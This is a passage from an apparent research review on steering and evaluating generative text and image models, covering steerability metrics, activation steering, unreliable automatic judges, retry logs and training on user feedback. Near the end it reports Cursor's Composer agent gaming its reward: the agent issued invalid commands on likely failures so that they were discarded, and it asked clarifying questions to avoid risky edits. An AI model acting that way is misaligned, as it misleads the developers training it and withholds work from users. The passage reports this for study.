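On professional design tasks, question-and-answer exchanges with simulated users raised similarity to the reference image from 0.554 to 0.621 (higher is closer). Automatically rewriting the prompt without questions raised it only to 0.557. On everyday pictures, the exchanges raised similarity from 0.639 to 0.654. The confidence intervals overlapped in both cases. Simulated users also never get bored or change their minds, as real users can.

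The result for automatic rewriting fits RECOMPOSER's benchmark scores, which did not improve when the system planned alone. Elaborating a request seems to bring pictures closer to what someone wants mainly when that person adds information along the way. However, rewriting by a strong language model helped a good deal with the very hard requests in *GenOlympiad*.

Without a measure of closeness, even simple counts are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues present more edits as an advantage of their system, while Wen and colleagues present fewer requests for changes as an advantage of theirs. Both may be right, since one counts adjustments that people were glad to make and the other counts attempts to communicate a change, but the counts alone don't distinguish these two kinds of effort.

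Users' impressions are also limited evidence, as they were for composers whose sense of control was a poor guide to what listeners heard. In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026), one participant made a picture that was not close to the one he had been given, but still rated himself confident in completing the task.

An editable plan could make closeness easier to measure in ordinary use. When the host locks the palette and the composition, the plan becomes a written record of what the host intends for them. An evaluator could check every picture against that record, including the discarded ones, and report how often the first picture matched. Li and colleagues had such records from their participants but didn't report such a check.

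### What more control costs

Controls take effort to use. In the study with 128 people, the 64 who used the question-based system answered about 10.6 questions each and rated only 53% of them useful. Some wanted to skip a question or go back. Their reported workload did not differ significantly from that of people writing prompts by hand, so the questions may have replaced other work. Developers can reduce the effort by training models to choose better questions within a fixed limit, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) does.

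Controls can also force people to make decisions they would rather leave open. RECOMPOSER's users were glad to skip questions on which they had no opinion. A participant in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* disliked being guided at all during creative work. The right amount of control probably depends on how much the user has already decided. The host who knows where the boat should go needs the composition editor and has little use for a grid of ideas, while someone who has only a date for the party may need the grid and have little use for the editor.

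Experience also matters, though the benefit does not rise steadily with it. Among the 21 people in the story study who made game content every week as a hobby, 81% found it easier to express their goals with the full tool, compared with 52% of those who did such work less often and 64% of those who had never done it.

*Exploring Instant Photography using Generative AI* (2026) reports that when users of an experimental camera had more control over the input, they expected more of the picture and were more frustrated when it didn't match their expectations. A button labelled "locked" can cause the same frustration if the image model treats the lock as one of many requests and doesn't always follow it.

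A system that resolves every ambiguity before the image is made also removes some of the accidents that some users value. In *One Kiss* (2026), six people steered comics with emojis and reported that the lack of fine control encouraged a sense of discovery. One paired a clown with rain, got a distorted, surreal background and kept it as a plot twist. Writers interviewed for *Fabula* (2026), a storytelling tool built to remove inconsistencies, wanted unexpected turns, and two asked for an "absurdity dial" or more non sequiturs. RECOMPOSER's "guide" setting partly solves this by letting the host fix the layout and still let the style vary.

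A surprise can also replace an idea that the user wanted to keep. *Reflecting on Creative-Boundaries with an AI Co-Doodler* (2026) quotes a user of an AI drawing partner who had a clear idea, changed it because of what the system added, and called the result "a happy accident". The marketing manager who wanted a clay style also ended up with something else, but hadn't noticed. Both finished pictures would look like successes. If the manager had entered "clay" in a style element at the start, the word would still have been on the screen beside a picture that wasn't clay, and the manager could have decided whether to keep the idea.

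## Whether a requested change happens, and nothing else changes

A control marked "locked" works only if the model makes the change the user asked for, in the right amount, and leaves everything else alone. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured each of these separately for language models that rewrite text.

### Splitting a miss into two parts

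Chang and colleagues used simple programs to give every text four scores between 0 and 1, for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Reading difficulty, for example, depends on sentence length and syllables per word. Each text is then a point with four coordinates, and a request is a move from one point to another.

Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the point the user wants and $\hat z$ the rewritten text. The *steering error* is the straight-line distance between $z^*$ and $\hat z$. Part of the error $e = z^* - \hat z$ lies along the direction of the request ($e_\parallel$), and the rest lies at right angles to it ($e_\perp$). *Miscalibration* is too much or too little of the requested change, and *side effects* are changes nobody requested:

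$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert e_\parallel\rVert}{\lVert z^*-z_0\rVert}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\lVert e_\perp\rVert}{\lVert \hat z-z_0\rVert}$$

Suppose the host has written the text of the invitation and wants it to be more formal but no harder to read.

| | Formality | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| What the host wants | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| What the model writes | 0.6 | 0.6 |

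The host asked for 0.4 more formality and got 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Reading difficulty should have stayed the same but rose by 0.4. The text moved 0.5 in total (the square root of 0.3² + 0.4²), so the score for side effects is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Someone who checked only formality would see three-quarters of the requested change and miss the larger, unwanted rise in reading difficulty.

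The two scores are informative only together. A model that returns the text unchanged has no side effects, but its miscalibration is 1.

### What prompting, selection and training repaired

The main test used 64 texts from news, social media, novels and plot synopses, with 32 goals for each. Chang and colleagues spread the goals evenly, so some goals combined changes that people seldom request together, such as making a text more formal but shorter. The prompts used "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones.

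Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects fell only slightly. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median side effect for a single attempt, 0.718, which means the unrequested change was about as large as the change in the requested direction.

When the researchers asked only for text that was harder to read, the model also made it more formal. Many users might not mind, since difficult texts are often formal. But the model also had a higher steering error when asked to move the two attributes in opposite directions, as in "harder to read and less formal", than when asked to move them together (0.535 versus 0.404).

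Better prompts reduced miscalibration, but side effects remained severe with every wording. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding concrete instructions and removing the command to change nothing else cut miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444.

Best-of-n sampling, in which a program given the goal kept the draw with the lowest steering error, reduced both. With four draws, the small Llama model had an error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single draw from GPT-4.1. An evaluator who saw only the kept texts would therefore rank the small model above the much stronger GPT-4.1, as the masking claim predicts. But each doubling of the number of draws lowered the error by at most 0.031, and a user without such a reliable way to choose among draws would gain less.

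Chang and colleagues then trained the small model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for low steering error. They used an easier test with two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, only one of which was supposed to change. The table shows averages.

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one draw | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
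| After training, one draw | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training removed most of the miscalibration but none of the side effects. The low side-effect score before training is partly an artefact, because the model copied the original text word for word in 13% of cases. It no longer did so after training.

The choice of reward also mattered. When Chang and colleagues rewarded only low miscalibration, side effects rose to 0.366. Rewarding only the absence of side effects reduced them to 0.025 but raised miscalibration to 1.463, which is worse than leaving the text alone.

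They also report that training almost closed the gap in side effects between requests that move both attributes together and requests that move them in opposite directions. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes more independently. But the gap closed mainly because side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on the easier requests, those that move both attributes together. Side effects on the opposed requests hardly fell, from 0.330 to 0.317.

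### Which results a conversation can reach

Chang's group tested single requests. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked which results a user could bring about over a whole conversation. They borrowed their method from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft and robots.

In their description, $x_0$ is the opening of the conversation and $x_t$ is the model's output at turn $t$. The user's messages are the inputs $u_t$. A function $\phi$ represents the model, which turns the conversation so far into the next output, and a measurement $h$ turns that output into a value $y_t$, such as a formality score:

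$$x_t = \phi(x_{t-1},\dots,x_0;\,u_{t-1},\dots,u_0), \qquad y_t = h(x_t)$$

The *reachable set* of an opening contains every value that some series of messages can produce from it. The *controllable set* contains the values that users can reach from every opening. A looser version includes values that users can reach from at least a share $1-\alpha$ of openings. If a conversation that begins with a greeting can lead to a very formal story but one that begins with a joke can't, "very formal" is in the greeting's reachable set but not in the strict controllable set.

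Nobody can try every message, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the sets by sampling. They divide the scale into $N$ intervals and run $m$ random conversations from one opening. An interval that comes up with probability $p$ escapes all $m$ conversations with probability $(1-p)^m$, the same expression as the chance that n draws all fail. To keep the risk of missing any such interval below $\delta$, they need

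$$m \ge \max\!\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

With 10 intervals, and with both $p$ and $\delta$ at 5%, 104 conversations are enough. The researchers repeat this from $k$ random openings and keep only the values that appeared for all of them. The number of openings has to satisfy

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\varepsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error they tolerate and $\delta_C$ is the risk of exceeding it because of an unlucky choice of openings. For formality they ran 204 conversations from each of 61 openings, with $\alpha$ at 10%. At their chosen confidence level, the estimated set then contains hardly any values that fewer than 90% of openings can reach.

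A value outside the estimated set may be reachable from most openings. If a value is reachable from 95% of openings, there is still a 96% chance that it is unreachable from at least one of 61 random openings. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of messages and openings that the researchers sampled, so a cleverer prompt might reach more values.

In one experiment, three small language models were asked for stories with a given formality score on a scale from 0 to 1. When a story missed the requested score, the next message gave the model both that score and the actual one. Without examples, none of the models covered the whole scale within five turns. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered all of it and SmolLM3-3B covered 57%. Even when given both scores, the models often overshot.

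A model can cover the whole formality scale without following requests, because each story counts towards whatever formality it turns out to have. If a request for 0.8 produces a story at 0.3, then 0.3 counts as reachable, but a user who wants 0.3 has no reason to ask for 0.8. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured how closely results matched requests. Without examples, the largest Qwen model they tested, with 14 billion parameters, missed by about 0.25 on average, while random formality scores would miss by 0.33. With five examples, Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09.

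The image models had similar problems. Given prompts such as "White background. 7 dogs.", the best of four models produced more objects when asked for more, with a correlation above 0.9. But its median error was 3.5 objects, on requests for up to 20. Users had even less control over whether an object appeared in a corner or the centre, the kind of control the host needs for the boat. They had no control over colour saturation. These models are older than current commercial ones, and the prompts were very short.

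### Steering through activations

All the steering so far has been through words. *Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. Users can't normally do this through a chat window, but a developer with access to the model could connect it to a slider.

The simplest method takes a difference of means. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, applied it to 500 concepts as follows:

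1. Collect 72 responses that express the concept and 72 that don't.
2. Run them through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations within each group and subtract the second average from the first. Scale the result to a length of 1.
4. While the model writes a new answer, add a multiple of this vector to its activations at that layer.

If $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$ are the two averages and $\alpha$ is now the strength of the steering, the new activation is

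$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\lVert \bar h^+ - \bar h^-\rVert}$$

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, one for formality and one for reading difficulty. The formal examples average (5, 6) and the informal ones (2, 2), so the difference is (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. Adding this vector with a strength of 5 raises formality by 3 and difficulty by 4. The developer wanted to change only formality, but difficulty also rises because the formal examples were harder to read. Using pairs of examples that differ only in formality would reduce this side effect, as long as the model represents the two attributes separately.

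The soft priors in Cococo changed note probabilities directly. A steering vector acts earlier in the computation, so its effect on the final words is harder to predict.

### How activation steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues compared these vectors with prompts and with fine-tuning (further training on examples). A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. The table shows averages for two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

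| Method | Overall score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector learned by training | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, which researchers then label with concepts. The vector methods did worse than prompting, even though the researchers tuned them for each concept by trying 14 strengths on some instructions and using the best one on the rest. Stronger steering always made answers less relevant.

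In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that these results underrate sparse autoencoders because many features had poor labels. They relabelled features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and on several forums reached scores close to LoRA's, though prompting still did better. They also kept only the feature–topic pairs that passed several filters, so their result applies to topics with a suitable feature, which a user's chosen topic may not have. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

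*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made the broadest comparison, testing 23 methods on the same two Gemma models for side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety, bias and truthfulness, among other things. Any activation method that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the steering. When the researchers gave the prompts in other languages, the target effect often survived, but answers tended to become less fluent and less relevant. Yang and colleagues still see a use for activation steering when a developer wants a very strong effect or needs to adjust its strength continuously, which prompts have no built-in way to do.

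*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) found that effective steering often made a model repeat itself. Steering was also much weaker on models already trained to follow instructions, which include most models people use. But it was better than prompting and fine-tuning at removing toxic language.

The comparison also depends on how specific the request is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerEval, a benchmark with three levels of detail. The first level specifies what to express, such as enthusiasm. The second specifies how to express it, such as with celebratory emphasis. The third requires exact wording, such as the word "hooray". The table shows scores from 0 to 4 for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over personality, sentiment and language features. The scores again combine concept,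 relevance and fluency.

| | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS, a vector learned by training | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Activation steering was the only method that gave weaker control as requests became more detailed. It matched prompting at the first level, but when the request was for exact wording, steering with the difference of means did no better than an unsteered model. One likely reason is that a vector shifts the whole answer in a general direction, whereas "hooray" has to appear at a particular point. A prompt can contain the word itself. Xu and colleagues suggest that *AxBench* favours prompting partly because many of its concepts are this specific.

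Vectors also vary in reliability. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) steered seven models towards the speech of people with different kinds of aphasia, a language disorder, and had experts label the answers. When the target was Broca's aphasia, the experts judged 37 of 90 answers to be scrambled text rather than any kind of aphasia. Among the remaining answers, at least one expert recognised Broca's aphasia in 84% when the vector came from one set of transcripts and in 54% when it came from another.

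*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors on new tasks. Vectors taken from prompts about style produced their traits much less when the model summarised texts or wrote emails. Combining up to four vectors weakened the traits and made the text less coherent, which is a serious limit for someone like the host, who has several requirements at once.

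Some researchers are trying to reduce the damage. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the vector and its strength together, which removes the need to search for a strength afterwards, and applies the vector to only a few tokens of the prompt. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate control channel into a model from the start of training, and reports stronger steering than prompts or activation methods achieve on comparable open models.

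### Fixing one part of a picture

Image tools can keep part of the output fixed without relying on the model to follow an instruction. With *spatial conditioning*, the user supplies a sketch, outline, depth map or pose along with the prompt. A model trained on pictures paired with such inputs takes the layout from them and the rest from the prompt. The host can draw a boat low on the left, which avoids the weak control over position that Cheng and colleagues found with words. The sketch only guides the model, so the boat may not match it exactly.

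*Masked editing* gives a firmer guarantee. The user marks a region, the model generates new content for it, and the program restores the original pixels everywhere else. If the host masks the sky and asks for navy, the fox outside the mask does not change.

The guarantee covers only the area outside the mask. Inside the mask, the model may add a moon that nobody asked for. And if the water reflected the old pink sky, the reflection stays pink because the host didn't mask the water. The picture is then wrong even though nothing outside the mask changed, since a navy sky should have changed the water too. "Nothing else changes" is therefore only an approximation of what users want.

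### When the automatic check is wrong

Most of these studies rely on software to decide whether an attribute is present. Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues (2026), in *Do NOT Classify and Count*, compared such checks with human judgement. They had language models write 10,000 short stories each with a positive, neutral or negative mood. Two computational linguists labelled 100 stories from each model, and classifiers labelled all of them. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share of stories with the requested mood depended heavily on the judge:

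| Judge | Share with the requested mood |
|---|---|
| Linguists | 87% |
| Small sentiment classifier | 61% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 80% |

Labelling more stories doesn't remove this kind of error. If $p$ is the true success rate, and the classifier accepts a share $t$ of the real successes and a share $f$ of the failures, it will report

$$p_{\text{reported}} = t\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

The small classifier accepted 60 of the 87 stories the linguists accepted and none of the 13 they rejected, so $t$ is 0.69 and $f$ is 0. Dividing the classifier's reported 61% by 0.69 gives 88%, very close to the linguists' figure.

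These error rates are uncertain because they come from only 100 stories. Saaro and colleagues therefore use a statistical model that estimates the true success rate and the classifier's errors together. After accounting for this uncertainty, they found that about 9,900 labels from GPT-5 added only about as much information as 87 to 104 more human labels, depending on which model wrote the stories.

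A biased check can also change which system looks better. Saaro and colleagues asked image models for a given number of animals. The linguists accepted 61 of 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 65 of 100 from FLUX.1, too small a difference to rank them. Automatic detectors checked 10,000 pictures from each model, enough for a difference of 2 percentage points to look conclusive. Stable Diffusion scored 2 points higher with one detector, and FLUX scored 4 points higher with another.

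Checks of relevance can also be unreliable. Macocco and colleagues rated about 1,200 texts and compared their ratings with those of their AI judge. Agreement was good on whether the concept was present (0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but much weaker on whether the text followed the instruction (0.46). For example, when asked to "Explain a belief", one model defined the word "belief". The AI judge counted this as following the instruction, but the human raters considered it a fault. Jørgensen and Hansen found cases where the *AxBench* judge was too strict, giving a zero for the concept to text that was clearly about it.

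Chang and colleagues avoided unreliable judges by using fixed formulas. The formulas give exact, repeatable scores but can miss part of what a word means. For example, breaking up long sentences lowers the reading-difficulty score even if the argument is no easier to follow. A model trained to hit such a score may learn to do only what the formula measures.

### What an accurate control proves

An accurate control shows that someone can move an attribute to a chosen value, but an ordinary user may not be able to find the right setting. Vafa and colleagues tested this with people. In *AxBench*, researchers chose the strength of each vector with the help of an automatic judge. A user with a slider has to find that strength by trial and error, so part of any improvement will come from having several versions to choose from.

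The measured attribute may also differ from what the user meant. Suppose the host asks for a "more formal" invitation because an older relative found the first one flippant. The formality score that Chang's group used depends on the mix of parts of speech. A model could raise the score to the requested level by using more nouns while keeping the joke that annoyed the relative. Miscalibration and side effects would then both be zero on the measured attributes, but the host would still have to rewrite the invitation.

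Conversely, users may welcome a change that counts as a side effect. A host who asks for a more formal invitation may be glad if it also becomes longer, because formal invitations usually give more details. To find out which side effects are welcome, researchers could ask users to choose between two rewrites, one that changes only the named attribute and one that also changes the attributes that usually go with it. If users regularly preferred the second, a benchmark that penalised it would favour precision over what users intend.

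## What retries in chat logs tell the developer

A company that logs every request to its image generator can count the pictures a user rejected, but it has to work out what each retry means.

### One log, several verdicts

Suppose a log contains three sessions. Anna accepts her first picture, Ben accepts his fifth, and Carla leaves after her third without accepting any. Now suppose the company keeps the same model but makes its retry button slower, so that Ben and Carla both leave after one picture.

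| | Original log | With the slower button |
|---|---|---|
| Final acceptance (sessions that end with an accepted picture) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| First-try acceptance | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Tries per accepted picture, all sessions | 9/2 = 4.5 | 3/1 = 3 |
| Tries per accepted picture, successful sessions only | 6/2 = 3 | 1/1 = 1 |

In the original log, most users eventually accept a picture, but most don't accept their first one. The slower button halves the share of users who eventually accept a picture, but it also reduces the number of tries per accepted picture. A developer who tracked only tries per accepted picture would conclude that the change had helped, although Ben now leaves without a picture he accepts.

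Dropping the abandoned sessions makes a system look much better than it is. If each picture has a 20% chance of being acceptable and everyone gives up after three tries, 49% of users accept a picture, after 1.9 tries on average. Someone who never gave up would need five on average. Dividing all the tries, including those of people who left, by the number of accepted pictures gives the right answer, but only if every try has the same chance of success. In practice, people with the hardest requests tend to stop before they produce enough failures to show how hard those requests are.

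First-try acceptance doesn't depend on patience, but it counts a user who likes the first picture and wants to see others as a failure.

### Complaints in two public chat logs

Chatbot users often state their objections. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare anonymous models, and WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to GPT models in return for their logs.

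The researchers hand-labelled the follow-up messages in 109 conversations for praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing a request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something the answer left out. By their count, 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat contained feedback, as did nearly every message from the fifth onwards, and little of this feedback was praise.

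These categories are broad enough that "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as negative feedback, even though the user may have thought of the label only after seeing the plot. So the counts don't show that most answers were bad.

To analyse more conversations, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label the messages. It found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of those it flagged contained some. When it also had to separate praise from complaints, only 30% of the messages it marked as negative were negative.

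Developers could still learn about users from the logs. Models refused fewer than 3% of requests, and refusals were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, so most complaints were about answers the model had attempted. In LMSYS, requests that led to complaints were vaguer than average, which suggests that some of the problems started with the request. Praise was an unreliable sign of quality because some users praised a model for going along with a harmful request. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would also reward compliance with harmful requests.

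Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, giving it either the request alone or the request with the old answer and the complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations with new answers of each kind. The table shows the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has short questions, while WildBench has long, detailed requests.

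| Training answers | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random requests, complaint not used | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, complaint not used | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that drew complaints, complaint used | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints helped with short questions but did considerable harm with detailed ones. The researchers suggest one possible reason is that a model trained to guess unstated wishes follows clear instructions less closely. The poor detector may also have contributed, since many of the "complaints" in the training data were probably ordinary messages.

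Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They had models revise answers with and without users' real feedback. Feedback raised the share of revisions that addressed the user's complaint from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. But when only the revision with feedback addressed the complaint, an AI judge preferred it to the other just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

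The researchers used another AI check to judge whether a revision had dealt with the complaint. Its agreement with human labels was weak on real conversations (0.24, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The evidence is firmer for answers the researchers had damaged on purpose, where agreement was 0.81 and feedback raised the large model's success from 86% to 96%.

Much feedback is also a poor measure of the original answer's quality. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A model classified only 48% of the feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

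### Retries that add no information

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, which contains over a million conversations. First requests made up 27.07% of messages. The rest fell into four classes:

| Follow-up message | Example | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| New request | A question on another topic | 40.40% |
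| Retry with feedback | "give me 20 more make them creative" | 26.51% |
| Retry without feedback | "give me 20 more" | 4.77% |
| Positive feedback | "Thank you" | 1.25% |

Retries with feedback made up 83% of messages after the fifth turn. Retries without feedback are the closest to resampling. In the example, a user asked for 20 summer camp themes, then 20 more creative ones, then just 20 more. The user may have been disappointed by the second list or liked it enough to want another. The model that sorted the messages was given two of the user's requests but not the answers, so it could not distinguish these cases.

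People press "regenerate" for various reasons too. On OpenAI's forum, *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, by ZhurinovBeket, describes using the button to collect several versions and choose among them. Another post, *Extend*, describes regenerating answers because of server errors. ChatGPT then prompted the user to rate the new response as better or worse than the first, which had been an error message. These are single anecdotes, but a developer who counted every press as a complaint would misread both.

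Which output a user keeps suggests why they retried. Someone who rejects pictures until one is good enough always keeps the last, while someone who collects five for variety and has no reason to favour the latest keeps the last only about a fifth of the time. Ben's single session can't show which habit is more common, but thousands like it would. The method works only if users can go back to earlier versions, and ZhurinovBeket wrote to complain that ChatGPT no longer allowed this.

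A product can also let users give a reason for retrying. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* describes a menu with the options "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise". The last two steer the model and record what the user found lacking, while "Try Again" leaves the reason unclear.

### Users who leave without comment

Jin and colleagues say praise is rare because satisfied users often just end the conversation. But users who have given up do the same, so the last answer in a log may be the best or the worst the user received.

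Even when people stay, their next message is weak evidence of how they felt about the last answer. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. Of 824 follow-up messages, 17.8% came after such an answer. The best methods for picking out those messages had an average precision of about 33%, compared with 17.8% for guessing. Some dissatisfied messages were as short as "SHORTER", and a change of subject could mean either annoyance or a finished task. These methods need a next message, so they can't detect dissatisfaction in anyone who left straight after a bad answer.

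The choice of classifier can also change whether users seem mostly satisfied or dissatisfied. According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), an automated sentiment analysis found more than four positive follow-ups for every negative one by mid-2025. In WildChat, retries with feedback were 21 times as common as praise. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but users can also ask for a revision in a cheerful tone. Neither figure includes people who left without replying.

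Developers can look for evidence outside the conversation. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) points out that a polite user who gives up still doesn't buy anything, and that a returned item or cancelled booking can reveal a failure later. A download of the invitation would be some evidence of success, though the host might download a picture to fix it by hand.

### Training on corrections

Jin's group used the logs to train Llama 3.1 8B. Their first method works as follows:

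1. Find a retry with feedback, such as a request for more statistics.
2. Have the model rewrite its previous answer to take the feedback into account.
3. Discard the rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original, and apply further quality filters.
4. Train the model to prefer the rewrite, given the original request and a summary of the user's tastes drawn from earlier conversations.

The last step uses a method called direct preference optimisation. Let $y^+$ be the preferred answer and $y^-$ the other one. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_0$ the probability before training. Leaving the request and the user summary out of the notation, training tries to maximise the average of

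$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the model learns the preference. The result improves when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the other.

This method can't use a retry without feedback, because the rewriting model would have no information about what to change. For requests without useful follow-ups, the researchers had the model write 64 answers. A reward model that took the user's tastes into account picked the best and the worst as a training pair. This is best-of-64 selection by a program, and the user never sees the candidates.

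To test the trained models, an AI judge compared their answers with the original ChatGPT answers, using conversations from 100 users.

| Model | Preferred to ChatGPT's original answer |
|---|---|
| Llama before training | 32.5% |
| Trained on rewrites made without the feedback | 46.3% |
| Trained on rewrites made with the feedback | 52.0% |
| Trained on the best and worst of 64 | 51.3% |

Rewrites made without the feedback achieved about 70% of the gain, so most of the gain didn't depend on what users had said. Similarly, the blind rewriter improved image prompts without seeing the goal. Feedback mattered more for matching personal taste. When the models also received the user summary while answering, training with feedback raised the personalisation score from 54.6% to 62.5%.

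Without the filters, the first method gained only 2.5 points instead of 23.4. One reason may be that the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers in the training data with new ones from Llama, although the users' complaints were about ChatGPT's answers.

### What a choice between two answers teaches

Companies also ask users directly for their preferences. Google, for example, sometimes shows users of its AI Studio two answers and asks which they prefer. The choice shows which answer the user preferred, but not whether either was what they wanted.

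The training formula has the same limit, because it depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. Doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the other's gives the same result as halving the first and cutting the second to an eighth of its original value. Nothing in the formula indicates whether the preferred answer was excellent or only less bad than the other.

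Suppose the host asks for a navy sky, gets two pictures with pink skies, and chooses the one with the better fox. The model can learn about foxes from that pair, but not about following the request for navy, because both skies are pink. It can learn to follow the request from other pairs, in which one sky is navy and the other pink. But if the model hardly ever produces what a user wants, few pairs will include it.

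The forum post *Stupid Feature* objects to having to choose between two bad answers. A "neither" button would solve this and record that both answers failed, which the forced choice hides.

Preferences can also shape what a model does when a request leaves something open. In 2024, Midjourney said its models had until then filled such gaps in ways that generally reflected its community's combined tastes, as The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images* reports. If most people like pink skies, a user who doesn't mention the sky will probably get a pink one.

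### How companies use the signals

Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists prompts, user interactions and preference data among its training material. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves through further training on conversations from people who haven't opted out. In these documents, neither company explains how it treats regenerated outputs.

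Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) found that the share of a coding tool's suggestions that developers accepted was a better predictor of how productive they felt than whether the code stayed in place. But GitHub warns in *The road to better completions* that focusing on acceptance can favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the accepted characters that remain in the code.

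Cursor, a code editor, trained its autocomplete model directly on acceptance. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. Unlike a choice between two answers, this reward can show that no available suggestion was good enough.

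The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of use, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before. They benefited from having fewer bad suggestions to dismiss, but the higher rate doesn't show that the model anticipated their intent more often.

Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions, and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that 2.28% more of its edits stayed in the code and that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

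They also describe what happened when failures were left out of the data. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to another program. Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor began counting them as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. A developer who leaves abandoned sessions out of the training data risks a similar problem, because the model would receive no penalty for an answer bad enough to drive the user away.

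## A copyright dispute over "rolling the dice" again

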